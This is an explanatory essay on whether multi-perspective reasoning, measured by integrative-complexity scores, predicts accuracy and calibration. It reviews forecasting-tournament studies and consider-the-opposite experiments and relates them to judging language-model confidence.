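Such a study would start with easy and hard factual questions that have known answers, and collect several answers to each from several models, along with answers written by people. At least two coders who had passed the official test would score every answer without knowing who wrote it or whether it was correct. They would score dialectical and elaborative complexity separately. They would also need to show that they agree on model text, since their 0.85 on the official test came from scoring human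 paragraphs. The sample should include plenty of answers at 5 and above, because the official test has only five such paragraphs and a scorer can do respectably on it while failing on all five.

The researchers would have to fix the length of the answers. They could ask for about 150 words and compare only those close to that length. Truncating longer answers would be worse, because the integration often comes in the last sentence.

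Two alterations to the text would then show whether a scorer responds to connectives or to content. In the first, an editor removes connectives such as "however" and "on the other hand" but leaves the substance intact. "Deaths fell here. They also fell in cities that changed nothing" still contains two considerations, so a valid score should hardly move. In the second, the editor keeps the connectives but scrambles the content, for example by replacing the second half of each answer with the second half of an answer to a different question. A valid score should then fall sharply. AutoIC's score would tend to fall after the first alteration and hold steady after the second. The coders should score the altered texts too, because removing connectives can make the relation between two views unclear, and then a somewhat lower score is correct.

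If a language model does the scoring, researchers should refine its instructions on one part of the hand-scored answers and report how closely its scores match the human coders' on the rest. They should also test whether it overrates text from its own model family by comparing its scores with the coders' separately for each author of the answers.

The remaining check is whether the complexity score predicts error on individual questions. Researchers should compare right and wrong answers that the same model gave to the same question, so that question difficulty doesn't drive the result, and see whether the complexity score distinguishes them. They should also test whether adding the complexity score to the model's stated confidence improves the Brier score on new questions. A scorer could match the human coders, hold up under both alterations and still fail this check, because complexity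 and correctness are independent, according to the scale's developers. It would then be a sound measure of how a model's prose is structured, but it would not help determine whether the model's confidence is right.

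## Reasoning style and accuracy among human forecasters

Nobody has shown whether complexity scores predict a language model's mistakes, but psychologists have studied a similar question about people for decades. Forecasting suits this question because forecasters state probabilities, often write down their reasons, and eventually find out what happened. On average, forecasters who weigh conflicting considerations are somewhat more accurate than those who don't. It is less clear whether they are also better calibrated, or whether the weighing makes them more accurate.

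### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known study is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who published it in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. The project ran for almost 20 years, and its first round covered almost 30,000 predictions by nearly 300 experts. According to an online chapter about the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated three possible outcomes for each event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then scored the experts separately on calibration and discrimination.

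He also gave them a questionnaire about how they think. One item, which Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reproduces, refers to an essay by Isaiah Berlin in which the hedgehog knows one big thing and the fox knows many small things. Experts said which animal they resembled. They also said, for example, whether they found indecisive people annoying (a hedgehog's answer) or could usually see how both sides of a conflict might be right (a fox's answer). Tetlock weighted the items using factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to go together, and placed each expert on a scale from fox to hedgehog. The labels therefore describe how experts saw their own thinking in general, not how they reasoned about any particular forecast.

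Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination than hedgehogs. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog summary of the book, lists scores on a combined measure where higher is better and the average expert scores 0. Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, below the −0.01 for random guessing. Simple rules that extrapolated from past trends did better than foxes, scoring 0.025 to 0.035, and the best statistical models scored 0.07. The best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the best models averaged 47%.

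Thinking style was the strongest predictor of accuracy that Tetlock found. Education, years of experience and access to classified information were not significantly related to accuracy, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Hedgehogs were even less accurate in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because expertise gave them more ways to defend a favourite theory.

Foxes also reached less confident conclusions, and LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* notes that hedgehogs predicted change too often. Since most of the experts were overconfident, caution alone could explain why foxes were better calibrated, but it can't easily explain their better discrimination, which a uniform cut in confidence would leave unchanged. The foxes must have had a better idea of which outcomes were likely. Tetlock's study is therefore unusually relevant to whether multi-perspective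 reasoning improves discrimination, although he observed the experts' styles and did not assign them. More openness is not always better, since foxes became less accurate when Tetlock had them work through a range of alternative scenarios.

### Open-mindedness in a forecasting tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, began a forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers were on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who forecast up to 199 events over two years, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. They measured accuracy by each person's average Brier score, standardised within each question so that people gained nothing by choosing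 easy ones.

Before forecasting, the volunteers completed three measures of open-mindedness: a seven-item scale of actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view), an 11-item scale of the need for quick and definite answers, and a single question asking whether they were more like a fox or a hedgehog. The correlations with the Brier score were −0.10, 0.03 and 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so all three are in the expected direction, but they are very small. Even the largest accounts for only 1% of the variation in accuracy. Mellers and colleagues count only the first as statistically significant, but the fox question's correlation is almost as large, so there is little reason to think that only one of the two predicts accuracy.

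Poor measurement partly explains why the correlation is weak. The volunteers averaged 5.91 out of 7 on open-minded thinking, which left little room for differences between them, and the scale's reliability was only 0.65. Still, the standard correction for unreliability in both the scale and the accuracy scores strengthens the correlation only to about −0.13.

Other characteristics predicted accuracy much better. The correlation with the Brier score was −0.49 for how often people updated their forecasts, −0.30 for time spent deliberating, and −0.22 each for intelligence and political knowledge. In a regression that also included intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, open-minded thinking was no longer a significant predictor, though a small effect remained in a more elaborate model of the same data. These results all concern overall accuracy. Mellers and colleagues did not relate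 open-mindedness to calibration separately, so their data don't show whether open-minded forecasters were less overconfident or had better information.

### What accurate forecasters write

A written rationale reflects a person's reasoning on a particular question more directly than a personality scale does. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) compared the rationales of more and less accurate forecasters in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* The detailed results are in their manuscript, which first circulated as *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*.

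They scored the rationales with AutoIC, the vocabulary-based program for integrative complexity, and with LIWC, whose "tentativeness" category counts words like "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems". They also built a detector for comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that a forecaster can use to estimate how often something happens. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's desire for attention, while another began to build a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

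Karvetski and colleagues predicted that dialectical complexity would correlate with accuracy and that elaborative complexity would not. Earlier research had found that people whose writing is dialectically complex are less confident in their views, while those whose writing is elaboratively complex are more confident. Since forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident, the less confident group should be more accurate. This reasoning would hold even if dialectical thinkers were just more cautious about everything.

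Study 1 used data from a 2019 IARPA tournament whose forecasters were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After excluding very short rationales and questions that were already nearly settled, the researchers had 27,507 rationales from 485 people. They measured each person's accuracy by comparing their Brier scores with those of a consensus forecast on the same day. Accuracy correlated with dialectical complexity at 0.20, comparison classes at 0.18, overall integrative complexity at 0.17, tentative words at 0.17, length at 0.12 and elaborative complexity at 0.11.

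Length complicates these figures because it correlated above 0.70 with all three complexity scores. If we assume a correlation of exactly 0.70 and control for length, dialectical complexity still correlates with accuracy at about 0.16, but the correlation for elaborative complexity falls to about 0.04. As the researchers had predicted, writing more in support of a single view was associated with almost no extra accuracy.

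Study 2 used four years of Good Judgment Project data, with 69,263 rationales and 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year). Accuracy correlated at 0.28 with dialectical complexity and at 0.32 with the use of comparison classes. These correlations are higher than in Study 1, but the data pool people who worked alone, people who worked in teams, and "superforecasters", the top performers whom the project put in elite teams. Teammates shared news and criticised each other's arguments, which could have improved their forecasts and added objections to their rationales without either one causing the other.

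Tentative words had almost no relationship with accuracy in Study 2 (0.03). Karvetski and colleagues were partly trying to replicate *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020), which found that better forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open used more tentative language. Study 1 agreed with that result, but Study 2 did not. The researchers suggest that a tournament's rules and incentives may affect which words go with accuracy. A casual forecaster who writes "perhaps" may at least have noticed that the question is hard, while an experienced one may express that uncertainty in the probability instead. Hedges were a much less dependable sign of accuracy than mentions of competing considerations.

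Forecasters' writing also indicated their accuracy better than their own reports of their methods did. In the fourth year, forecasters could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking it correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the detector's score for the text correlated at 0.33.

### Training, teamwork and judging the reasoning

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams. In the fourth year it also tested "process accountability", in which forecasters expected the organisers to judge how well their rationales followed the training guidelines rather than how accurate their forecasts were. The guidelines included looking for comparison classes and considering other perspectives.

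Karvetski and colleagues estimated how each condition was related to accuracy and to the text. The table shows their estimates, except for the fifth column, which adds the effect of the extra words. AutoIC's dialectical score rose by about 0.006 per word, so the 16 extra words that went with training account for a rise of about 0.10.

| Condition | Accuracy (standard deviations) | Extra words | Dialectical complexity at equal length | Dialectical complexity including extra length | Tentative words at equal length (LIWC points) |
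|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.09 | +15.9 | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.41 |
| Teamwork | +0.18 | +8.5 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Process accountability | +0.04 | +20.6 | +0.02 | +0.14 | −0.24 |
| Superforecaster status | +0.23 | +25.7 | +0.09 | +0.24 | −0.13 |

Training raised the forecasters' dialectical complexity and reduced their tentative wording. This is good evidence that weighing several considerations and sounding unsure are different habits. A developer who measured only tentative wording would have concluded that training made them less open to other views.

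Process accountability, in which the organisers judged forecasters on their visible reasoning, added about 21 words to each rationale but improved accuracy very little. The benefit looks even smaller in the group averages for the fourth year. Trained people working alone averaged 0.00 with process accountability and 0.01 without it, and trained teams averaged 0.18 with it and 0.21 without it.

The columns for dialectical complexity show that training, teamwork and process accountability all raised the score by nearly the same amount before adjusting for length, although their accuracy gains differed by a factor of more than four. At equal length, the increases in complexity are in the same order as the gains in accuracy and roughly proportional to them. This fits the idea that the density of competing considerations matters more than the total amount of complex-sounding text. The evidence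 is weak, however, because it compares only four rounded numbers and superforecasters earned their status by being accurate.

The random assignment also doesn't guarantee comparable groups, because the analysis includes only people who made at least ten forecasts in a year with rationales of ten or more words, and the conditions may have differed in who met that standard. The project had assigned 750 people to teams and 600 to work alone, but in the third year 326 members of ordinary teams qualified and only 86 people working alone did.

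### Sixty patterns scored by a language model

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, reanalyzed the Good Judgment Project's data with a better method. They defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, in plain language and had GPT-4o score each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern. They then combined the scores into one number using LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little, and tested the formula only on data they had not used to fit it.

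The main analysis covered 55,463 forecasts on yes-or-no questions. The researchers measured each forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people. The combined marker score correlated with this measure at 0.19, while a similar combination of older text measures, including AutoIC and LIWC, correlated at 0.06. For a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. The markers account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts and 26% of the variation between forecasters.

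The comparison with older measures is not quite fair because GPT-4o saw the question, the date and the forecaster's probability along with the rationale, while AutoIC and LIWC use only the rationale's text. The marker with the largest positive weight at both levels was "Forecast and Rationale Align", which is present when the probability matches the outcome and the degree of uncertainty in the text. Some of the markers' advantage may therefore come from GPT-4o seeing the probability rather than from better assessment of the reasoning.

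GPT-4o might also have learned the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015 during training. To address this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same formula to separate forecasts about events in the summer of 2025, long after the model's training data ended. The correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 per forecast and 0.46 per forecaster, so memorized outcomes probably explain little of the main result.

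Five of the sixty markers relate directly to multi-perspective reasoning and hedging. The table shows their weights in the LASSO formulas. A positive weight means that a higher score is associated with better accuracy after controlling for the other markers.

| Marker | What it records | Expected direction | Weight per forecast | Weight per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical Reasoning | Considerations that point to different conclusions | Positive | Dropped | Dropped |
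| Actively Open Minded | Seeking contrary evidence and being willing to change one's mind | Positive | Dropped | +0.003 |
| Speculative Terms | Speculation using words like "could" or "might" | Negative | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Extreme Confidence | Claims that the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | Negative | −0.019 | Dropped |
| Wallowing in Uncertainty | Complaints that the situation is too complex to forecast | Negative | Dropped | +0.011 |

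Neither formula included Dialectical Reasoning, which is surprising given the 2022 results from much of the same data. The marker may still be related to accuracy, because LASSO can drop a predictor when others carry the same information. A rationale that considers conflicting evidence will also tend to score low on markers such as "Confirmation Bias" and "Simplification Bias", which had negative weights in both formulas. Checking whether a rationale is one-sided may be more useful than checking whether it contains a "however".

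Hedging had a negative weight this time, so forecasters who wrote more about what "could" or "might" happen tended to be less accurate, holding the rationale's other features constant. The relationship was positive in Zong, Ritter and Hovy's study and in Study 1 of 2022, and near zero in Study 2, so these results show no consistent relationship between tentative wording and accuracy. The measures also differ, since GPT-4o was used to detect speculation, while LIWC counts words.

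Extreme Confidence had the largest negative weight per forecast, which is consistent with the overconfidence account. But "Inevitable or Impossible", a similar marker for statements that an outcome is bound to happen or cannot happen, had a positive weight in both formulas (0.011 and 0.014). Forecasters who called something impossible may often have been right, because many questions ask about dramatic events that rarely occur within a few months. A forecaster who always avoided strong language could therefore lose accuracy on the questions where it was justified.

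Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who complained that a question was too hard to forecast, which the study called "Wallowing in Uncertainty", were slightly better forecasters on average (raw correlation with accuracy of 0.12). However, the measure's weight per forecast was zero, so the complaint seems to indicate more about the forecaster's skill than about the accuracy of the forecast it accompanies.

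The markers identified bad forecasts much better than good ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, average accuracy rose steeply across the bottom three groups (from −0.13 to −0.04) and then barely changed. Obvious faults in a rationale are a reasonable warning that the forecast is poor, but their absence doesn't show that the forecast is excellent.

### People reward long explanations

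During the tournament's last season, other forecasters, who did not see the accompanying probabilities, rated selected rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they applied the training guidelines. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each, Karvetski and colleagues found that average ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the marker score. Ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the rationale's length, although length had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

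Besides length, the raters responded to content. They tended to like rationales that stated specific facts and to dislike those that were vague or based on gut feeling. These preferences were sensible, but the raters weighted the features badly. In a regression on all the markers together with length, length had the largest weight in predicting ratings and a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme Confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy and almost none in predicting ratings. So the raters, though they were experienced forecasters with a checklist, did little to penalise the kind of overconfidence that went with the worst forecasts. This is discouraging for RLHF, which trains models on people's judgments of written answers.

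The ratings did better on the 2025 forecasts, where people rated how helpful each rationale was. They correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly above the markers' 0.16, but the markers remained better at identifying accurate forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). Raters still preferred longer rationales (0.53).

### Accurate people and accurate forecasts

Most of the correlations above are about which people are more accurate, but calibration and discrimination depend on which forecasts deserve more confidence. The correlations can be high even if the text contains no information about individual forecasts.

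Suppose that a writing style correlates at 0.50 with forecasters' true skill, but that nobody writes differently when they are about to be wrong, so any correlation between style and accuracy comes entirely from differences between people. Suppose also that the standard deviation due to luck in a single forecast's score is five times that due to skill. The style then correlates with the accuracy of a single forecast at 0.50/√(1 + 25), or about 0.10. Averaging 25 forecasts per person cancels out much of the luck and raises the correlation to 0.50/√(1 + 25/25), or about 0.35.

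The real data probably contain some information about individual forecasts as well. Karvetski and colleagues fitted the formula on one season and applied it to the next. A rationale's own marker score correlated with the accuracy of its forecast at 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the writer's average profile over the season and 0.13 for the writer's accuracy in the previous season. The rationale therefore seems to add a little information beyond who wrote it. A clearer test would check whether the same person's more dialectical rationales went with their better forecasts.

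This distinction is especially important for language models because a model's user, like someone relying on a single forecaster, wants to know which of its answers to trust. A measure that mainly separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones might help someone choose between two models, but it would be of little use for deciding whether a model's 80% on one question should have been 60%.

The Brier score is also a problem when used alone, because it combines calibration and discrimination, and forecasters in an overconfident group can score better just by being more cautious. If dialectical writers are less confident, as the earlier research on attitudes suggests, that could explain at least part of their advantage. The 2015, 2022 and 2026 studies did not break down the link between style and accuracy in a way that would rule this out. Only Tetlock's study of foxes and hedgehogs scored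 calibration and discrimination separately, and it measured style by questionnaire.

The missing analysis would not be difficult with the same tournament data. Researchers could group forecasts by the dialectical complexity of their rationales, then calculate reliability and resolution for each group on comparable questions. If forecasts with more complex rationales had better reliability but the same resolution, the benefit would come mostly from caution. Higher resolution would suggest the forecasters had learned something from the opposing considerations.

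### Whether the style causes the accuracy

Even a strong correlation would not show that weighing several views makes people accurate, because skilled people may just happen to write that way. A forecaster who knows a lot about North Korea has more considerations to mention, but she would probably forecast well even if she mentioned none of them. Someone who spends an hour on a question will usually write a fuller rationale than someone who spends two minutes. Mellers and colleagues found that knowledge, intelligence, deliberation time and frequent updating all predicted accuracy better than open-mindedness did, and any of them could also affect how a person writes.

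Rationales are an imperfect record of reasoning because forecasters leave out steps that are hard to put into words, and they sometimes settle on a number first and justify it afterwards.

The tournament experiments provide only limited evidence on how reasoning style affects accuracy. In the 2022 analysis, training changed both forecasters' writing and their accuracy, but it taught base rates, averaging and the avoidance of several biases together, so any of these could have produced the benefit. The 2026 study looked separately at people who were new to a season. When the researchers adjusted for length, training significantly increased five markers, including "Statistical Reasoning" and "Fact Based". Dialectical Reasoning rose significantly only without this adjustment, and the trained group was no more accurate overall in that sample.

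Process accountability comes closest to testing the reasoning style, because it rewarded forecasters for the reasoning they wrote down. Its very small effect on accuracy counts against the idea that asking for better-looking reasoning is enough to improve forecasts. But it also had the smallest effect on dialectical complexity when length was held equal, so it may have failed to change how people thought. To find out whether considering the other side improves a forecast, researchers have to make people do it on some questions but not others, and compare their final confidence.

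## Experiments in which people consider opposing views

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since at least 1980. Asking people why they might be wrong often makes them a little less overconfident, but the evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones is weak. In some experiments it made their judgments worse.

A person who considers an opposing view may think of evidence she had overlooked, or make a second judgment whose errors partly cancel those of the first. Either can improve discrimination. She may also just move all her judgments toward the middle, which helps only if they were too extreme.

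### Writing reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten, they first listed every reason they could find for and against both answers and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7.

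In a second experiment, 200 other volunteers answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or both, and then stated a probability. The table compares the two sets of questions. "Reliability" is the miscalibration term of the Brier score, so lower is better.

| Reasons written | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reliability |
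|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing down supporting reasons changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of those anyway. Contradicting reasons were harder to think of. Of the 66 people asked for them, 11 wrote mostly supporting reasons instead, and the researchers left these people out of the main analysis.

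Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons improve calibration, but the contrast with writing one supporting and one contradicting reason is weaker than this suggests. Reliability fell by 0.006 in both groups, although the fall was statistically significant only in the group that wrote just contradicting reasons. They plausibly explain the weaker result by noting that people who wrote both kinds often made the contradicting reason a mere qualification of the supporting one. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve.

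For the first experiment, the researchers also reported resolution, the discrimination term of the Brier score. The Brier score fell from 0.246 to 0.209 when people wrote reasons. Perfect recalibration of the ordinary answers would have lowered it only to 0.224 (0.246 − 0.022), so writing reasons did more than recalibration could have. The extra gain came from more right answers and from better resolution, which doubled from 0.009 to 0.018. But neither change was statistically significant, so this is only a hint that people had found useful evidence.

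Another analysis of the same experiment suggests the opposite. If people were weighing the opposing evidence on each question, their confidence should have been lowest where that evidence was strongest. Koriat and colleagues found that confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and at 0.39 with the strength of the first reason against the rejected one. For the two kinds of contradicting reason, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.02. The researchers infer that having to write contradicting reasons lowered people's confidence in general, but that their confidence on each question still depended on the supporting evidence. This would be surface diffidence, which would have helped because these people were overconfident.

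*Categorical Confidence* raises a similar doubt. Asking people for contradicting reasons may work by suggesting that they should lower their stated confidence, without improving their sense of how much they know. Settling this would require a meta-analysis that pools such experiments and scores calibration and discrimination separately, and none appears to exist.

Considering opposing views does not always reduce overconfidence. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases, and some of them first listed reasons why they might not. Listing these reasons did not improve their calibration, perhaps because lawyers have probably already thought about the other side's arguments. *Known Unknowns* (2015) proposes another cause of overconfidence, which is that people neglect information they don't have. If so, recalling counterarguments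 would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

### Telling people to be fair

*Considering the opposite: a corrective strategy for social judgement* (Lord et al., 1984) compared asking people to be objective with asking them to consider the opposite, in two experiments with 150 people. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence on whether it deters murder. Such readers tend to find fault with research that contradicts them and become more convinced of their original view. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The other experiment applied the same idea to how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

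In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be unbiased did. People who are told to be fair probably think they already are, whereas a question about the opposite result gives them something specific to do. However, the experiments measured whether people judged evidence evenly, not whether they reached true conclusions or stated well-calibrated probabilities.

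Research on anchoring more clearly supports the idea that the technique brings new evidence to mind. An anchor is a number, such as a suggested price, that pulls people's estimates toward it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against an anchor weakened its pull, even among experts in a real-world setting. They explain that an anchor makes people think mainly of facts that fit it, and that listing arguments against it brings other facts to mind.

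### Expecting to justify a judgment

Experimenters can also encourage people to consider objections without asking them to. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed people how someone had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict the same person's answers to 16 more. One group believed their predictions were anonymous. Another learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after reading the answers.

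The people who knew in advance wrote more integratively complex descriptions, predicted more accurately and had more appropriate confidence than either of the other groups. Few other experiments measure all three outcomes together. People seem to have to expect questions while they are taking in the evidence, perhaps because they then notice the answers that don't fit their first impression. If the prospect of an interview only made people cautious, telling them about it after they had read the answers should have worked just as well, since they had not yet made their predictions.

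Later studies found smaller benefits. In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, Ruscio (2000) had 112 students use scores from a psychological test to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was. For each man, the students also gave a range that should contain the true value 75% of the time. Half the students expected to defend their strategy in a recorded discussion. This accountability made confidence more appropriate in some versions of the task, but it was unrelated to accuracy. The ranges were generally too narrow, so students could have looked better calibrated by widening every range equally, without knowing more about any of the men.

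Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) had people justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials of two learning tasks and found no change in accuracy or in how they made the judgments. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 people rated an interviewer's performance. Those who were accountable and knew that the supervisor had a low opinion of the interviewer gave lower ratings and were less accurate on one measure. Accountability to someone whose views people didn't know did not increase complexity as expected.

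### When more complex thinking uses irrelevant facts

People who try to consider everything may also consider things that don't matter. The dilution effect is the tendency to make a less extreme prediction when irrelevant details accompany a useful fact. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested whether having to justify a prediction strengthens this effect.

In one experiment, 160 students predicted the grade point average of someone called Robert, who they were told studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The students knew that the average at their university was about 3.0. Some also read details that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert played tennis a few times a month. Others read further evidence that pointed in the same direction as his study hours or the opposite one. Half of the students expected an interview about their impressions.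 The table shows how far their predictions were from 3.0 and the integrative complexity of their written thoughts, as scored by trained coders.

| Information about Robert | Distance from 3.0, not accountable | Distance from 3.0, accountable | Complexity, not accountable | Complexity, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Plus irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
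| Plus conflicting evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| Plus supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

Irrelevant details reduced the distance by 45% among students who were not accountable and by 82% among those who were. Accountable students' writing about the irrelevant details was almost as complex as their writing about real conflicting evidence. One of them decided that Robert was emotionally unstable, and therefore a poor student, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. The results were similar in a second scenario, about whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

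Accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others when given supporting evidence and were no more moderate when given study hours alone, so accountability didn't simply make predictions more moderate. The accountable students used more of what they read but didn't become better at judging what was relevant. Among those given irrelevant details, the more complex thinkers made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 between complexity and extremity). Among those given supporting evidence, the correlation was weakly positive (0.25).

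Confidence followed a different pattern from the predictions. When students separately rated their confidence in their grade predictions, accountable students averaged 4.39 and the others 4.71, and the gap did not vary significantly with the kind of evidence. Accountable students were a little less confident even when they had good reasons for an extreme prediction. This looks much more like a uniform drop in confidence than a response to the evidence.

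Robert was fictional, so nobody could check whether diluted predictions were less accurate. Real grades depend on far more than study hours, so a prediction based on hours alone may well be too extreme. Ruscio therefore expected a moderate amount of dilution to improve accuracy. If it did, the information about tennis would have helped only by moving the students' predictions toward the average, since it had no bearing on Robert's grades.

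### Averaging two guesses from the same person

Averaging the guesses of several people usually reduces error because some guess too high and others too low. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed that one person could get part of this benefit by disagreeing with herself, a method they call dialectical bootstrapping. She makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, decides whether it was too high or too low, and makes a second estimate from this new perspective. She then averages the two.

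A second estimate can improve accuracy when averaged with the first, even if it is the less accurate of the two. If the first is too high by e, the average is closer to the truth than the first whenever the second lies between 3e below the truth and e above it. For example, if an event happened in 1800 and someone first guesses 1830, any second guess between 1710 and 1830 will help. A second guess of 1720 is 80 years too early, but it brings the average to 1775, which is off by 25 years instead of 30.

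For probabilities, a short identity shows what averaging can achieve. If p₁ and p₂ are two probabilities for the same answer and y is the outcome, then

((p₁ + p₂)/2 − y)² = ½(p₁ − y)² + ½(p₂ − y)² − ¼(p₁ − p₂)²

The average of the two probabilities therefore always has a better Brier score than the mean of their separate scores, and the advantage grows as the probabilities move apart. The average can still score worse than the first probability if the second is much worse.

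Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events. For the 50 students who followed the dialectical instructions, averaging their two guesses reduced error by 4.1%. For the 51 who guessed again without those instructions, it reduced error by 0.3%, while averaging with another student's guess would have reduced it by 7.1%. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth in 13.6% of cases with the dialectical instructions and in 7.9% without them.

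*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, by White and Antonakis, used the same data to show that the advantage of the dialectical instructions depends on how it is measured. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20.2% of the time, and each repeat counts as zero improvement, so the median was zero for 29 of these 51 students. Students given the dialectical instructions repeated their first answer only 0.7% of the time. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

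Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the result depends on the measure. They see no reason to remove people's reluctance to change an answer from the comparison, because that reluctance is a real psychological fact. That is fair, but someone who only wants smaller errors has little reason to prefer the dialectical instructions if both groups improved by the same number of years. The benefit of averaging two ordinary guesses is better supported, since Steegen et al. (2014) replicated it in a preregistered study.

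One step in the instructions may do harm. In nine preregistered experiments with 8,465 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, asked some participants whether their first guess was too high or too low before they guessed again. The question made people more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme in the same direction as the first. For example, a second guess of 20% after a first guess of 30% helps if the question is what share of people prefer Indian food to Mexican food (16% in one of the surveys), but hurts if it is what share own an iPad (43%). Most of the questions did not have extreme answers, and for these the extra question reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses and sometimes reversed it.

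Gaertig and Simmons explain how choosing a direction for the second guess could go wrong. If a person's guesses vary randomly around the truth, a fresh second guess will probably correct the first, and they calculate that the average of the two beats the first guess 64% of the time. But a first guess is usually a person's best guess, so she may have no idea which way it is wrong. If she makes her second guess by moving from the first in a random direction, the average beats the first guess only 44% of the time.

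Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* describes a variant in which people make the second estimate from the perspective of someone they often disagree with. Five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults found that this gave accurate averages, but a reanalysis found no gain. Three further preregistered experiments with 2,884 adults suggest that this is because taking a disagreeing perspective helps on difficult questions but hurts on easier ones. A second guess improves the average only if it falls within a range four times as wide as the first guess's error, so when the first guess is nearly right, a very different second guess will usually fall outside that range.

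The gain from arguing with oneself is also limited, because the second guess comes from the same knowledge as the first. In three guessing competitions with 1.2 million entries, the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people.

### Imagining too many alternatives

Tetlock's study of foxes and hedgehogs had experts work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Planners use such exercises to stop people from fixating on one expected future. Afterwards, the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were affected most because they were more willing to take each scenario seriously, and a detailed story about how something could happen makes it seem more likely.

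Suppose an expert gives 60% to no change in a country, 25% to improvement and 15% to decline. After imagining how each could come about, she gives 55%, 40% and 35%, which add up to 130%. A language model is inconsistent in the same way when it gives 60% to each of two birth years for one man. Dividing by the total makes her numbers add up to 100% again, but "no change" is now at 42%. Her probabilities have become more even, although the exercise gave her no evidence about the country. If her original 60% was well calibrated, her expected Brier score on that outcome is worse by (0.42 − 0.60)², or about 0.03.

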